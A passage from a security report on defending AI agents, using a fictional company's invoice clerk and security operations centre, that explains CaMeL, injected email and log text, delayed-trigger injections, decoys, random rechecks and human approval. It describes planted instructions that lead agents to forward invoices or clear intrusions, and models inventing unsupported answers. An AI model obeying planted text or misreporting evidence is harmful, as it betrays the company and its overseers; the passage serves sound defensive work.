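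*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that applies such limits more finely. Suppose a clerk at Marlow types, "Send Anna Weber the invoice she asks for in her latest email."

1. A first model, the privileged one, sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program: find Weber's latest email, extract the invoice number, fetch that invoice and send it to Weber's address on file.
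2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the invoice number, a second model reads the email. This quarantined model has no tools, and its answer has to fit the form that the program expects.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may see it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, after the older idea that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy.
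5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that people wrote in advance. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to an outside address. The instruction may fully deceive the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value where the program expects an invoice number. The program has no step that forwards all the invoices, and the model that wrote the program never received the email.

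The attacker can still supply a false invoice number, perhaps one from a competitor's invoice, so CaMeL needs the labels and rules as well as the two models. A rule that an invoice may go only to the customer named on it would block the message. If Marlow forgot to write that rule, the competitor's invoice would go out.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for agents. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, while the same kind of agent without the defence completed 84 percent. (The first version of the paper gave 67 percent for CaMeL.) CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task, which makes each task more expensive.

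The loss would probably be larger for some of Marlow's work. CaMeL works best when the clerk's request determines the steps. If the clerk types "do whatever this customer needs", the privileged model can't write the program, because the steps depend on an email it isn't allowed to read.

Later work on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen found a much larger loss of performance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had a trusted model write the whole plan, with alternatives for different situations, before the agent saw any screen. Their system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. It blocked injected instructions, but an attacker could still alter the screen's contents so that the agent took the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

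In some looser versions of the idea, the agent fixes its plan before reading outside text, but the results later return to the main conversation, which creates a further weakness. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this by planting an instruction that takes effect only when the user next says something ordinary, such as "thanks". The agent then treats the instruction as part of a new request.

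CaMeL also can't ensure that what a model writes is true. If the clerk asks for a summary of Weber's email, the email can still corrupt the summary, because a false sentence doesn't break any rule about where data may go. This is a serious gap for a SOC, since an attacker may want only to make the summary false.

### Making a false verdict harder to produce

A security operations centre can start by recording who wrote each part of a log. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) separate log fields generated by the cloud provider from those supplied by the client. They recommend limiting the length of client-supplied text and clearly marking where it begins and ends before a model reads it. They also recommend that software that links related events ignore this text. Their prototype implements only the last of these measures, and they say such a system should not go into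 production without the others.

Labels inside the prompt aren't enough, since Pandey and Bhujang's model still accepted many false claims from fields it had been told not to trust. Software outside the model has to use the labels too. Marlow's SOC could require the model to cite specific records for every "benign" verdict, then check automatically that the records exist and that the attacker didn't write the decisive field. If an attacker uses a browser label to claim that a SOC manager approved the activity, the software looks for the approval in Marlow's own change records, finds none and sends the alert to a person.

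The requirement also counters language models' tendency to fill gaps in the evidence with plausible answers, which happens even without an attacker. Manivannan and Alharthi note that a model with ten fields to fill and evidence for only six will produce ten plausible answers. Their system restricts reports to what the agent observed, and in ten staged intrusions they could trace every claim to a record. The system reconstructed nine of the ten intrusions completely, in four to five minutes each. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because they scored the reports themselves and didn't compare the system with anything else.

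A model can accurately cite genuine records and still miss an intrusion, because an intruder with a stolen token leaves records that show an approved service at work.

An independent detector may catch what the model clears, and a decoy is particularly easy to set up. Marlow could create a storage folder called "customer-backups" that no employee or program has any reason to open. Anyone who opens it is probably an intruder, so the decoy largely avoids the false alarms that make other detectors hard to use. Text in a log also can't stop the decoy from raising the alarm. However, the decoy won't detect an intruder who never accesses it, and an intruder who can write to it gains another place to plant text for the model.

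### Rechecking what the AI dismissed

Suppose Marlow's AI dismisses 1,000 alerts a day and the SOC rechecks 50 of them, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, that takes one analyst a little over eight hours. Any single attack among the dismissed alerts has only a 5 percent chance of being in the sample. If an attacker uses the same trick on twenty alerts, though, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

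1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

So the sample can reveal a blind spot, but it is a poor way to stop a particular attack. It also can't show that there is no blind spot. If 300 rechecks over six days found no mistakes, Marlow could say with about 95 percent confidence that the AI wrongly dismisses fewer than 1 percent of alerts. At 1,000 alerts a day, the AI could still miss nearly ten attacks a day.

The analysts should see the alert without the AI's verdict, since a wrong verdict misled many of the professionals in Bono's experiment.

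### Human approval and its limits

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a person approve any action that is hard to reverse or would do great harm if wrong, such as deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides this itself can be persuaded not to ask for it. Requests to delete logs should wait in quarantine until someone has reviewed them.

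One objection to requiring human approval is that it gives attackers more time when the approver is unavailable. The approver may be asleep, as some of LiteLLM's staff were during the October attack. Another objection is that approval becomes a reflex. An analyst who has approved 200 sensible requests is unlikely to study the next one closely.

Both objections are strong if every action needs approval, and weaker if few do. Marlow could let software disconnect a laptop without approval, since an analyst can reconnect it a few minutes later, but still require approval for changes to DNS records or backups. It would also have to cap automatic disconnections, or an attacker could use false alarms to shut down the office. The approver should see the change itself ("send all company email to this new server"), not only the agent's explanation, which can sound reasonable even when an attacker has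 shaped it.

 

### What the official guidance requires

Almost all official guidance on AI agents is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its May 2026 guidance with CISA, the NCSC and three other agencies. Its strongest recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Marlow goes against this by giving its assistant an administrator key, but it breaks no rule by doing so. The document contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them or estimate how much each reduces the risk, so a small company may struggle to know where to begin.

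The NCSC's own summary, which New Business reprinted, is easier to apply. The NCSC advises companies to consider first whether a task needs AI at all. Before connecting an agent, they should decide who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. The NCSC concludes that an agent is not ready for deployment if the company can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

The NCSC followed this with more technical advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that the advice is interim and will be replaced by formal guidance. The NCSC suggests running new agents during office hours at first, when people are there to watch them, and allowing them to run at night and on weekends only after the controls have been shown to work.

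Two US documents from October are also voluntary. One sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent goes out of control, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The other advises AI developers on securing the environments where they test new models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

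The NCSC refers companies to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that lists baseline security requirements for AI systems. Companies have to follow it only if a law or contract says so. CISA refers readers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which concerns how quickly US federal civilian agencies must install security updates. Private companies don't have to follow it but can use it as a guide.

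### Measures and what they leave exposed

| Measure | Link it cuts | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tokens | From a stolen token to unrelated data and tools | Everything within the token's scope |
| Short-lived tokens | From an old theft to later use | Use before expiry, and renewal with a stolen refresh token |
| Credential proxy | From the agent's server to a copied key | Requests that a hijacked agent sends through the proxy |
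| Separate identity for each agent | From one agent's credentials to another's access | Whatever the compromised agent may do itself |
| Servers off the public internet | From a stranger to a flaw in the server | Attacks through email, packages or staff accounts |
| Approved network destinations | From stolen data to the attacker's server | Leaks through approved services, such as email |
| Packages pinned by hash | From a new malicious release to the company's machines | Malware in the pinned version, and flaws that a newer one repairs |
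| Fast, tested revocation | From a known theft to further use | Data already taken, and credentials nobody listed |
| Filters for hostile text | From some planted text to the model | Attacks that someone has adapted to the filter |
| CaMeL and similar designs | From planted text to unplanned actions | False summaries, missing rules and misleading data |
| Origin labels and cited evidence | From text in a log to a benign verdict | Genuine records of an intruder using valid credentials |
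| Independent detector or decoy | From a mistaken AI verdict to an unnoticed attack | Attacks that both miss |
| Random rechecks of dismissed alerts | From a repeated trick to a lasting blind spot | Rare attacks, and harm done before the recheck |
| Human approval | From a hijacked agent to irreversible changes | Fast attacks, and requests approved by reflex |
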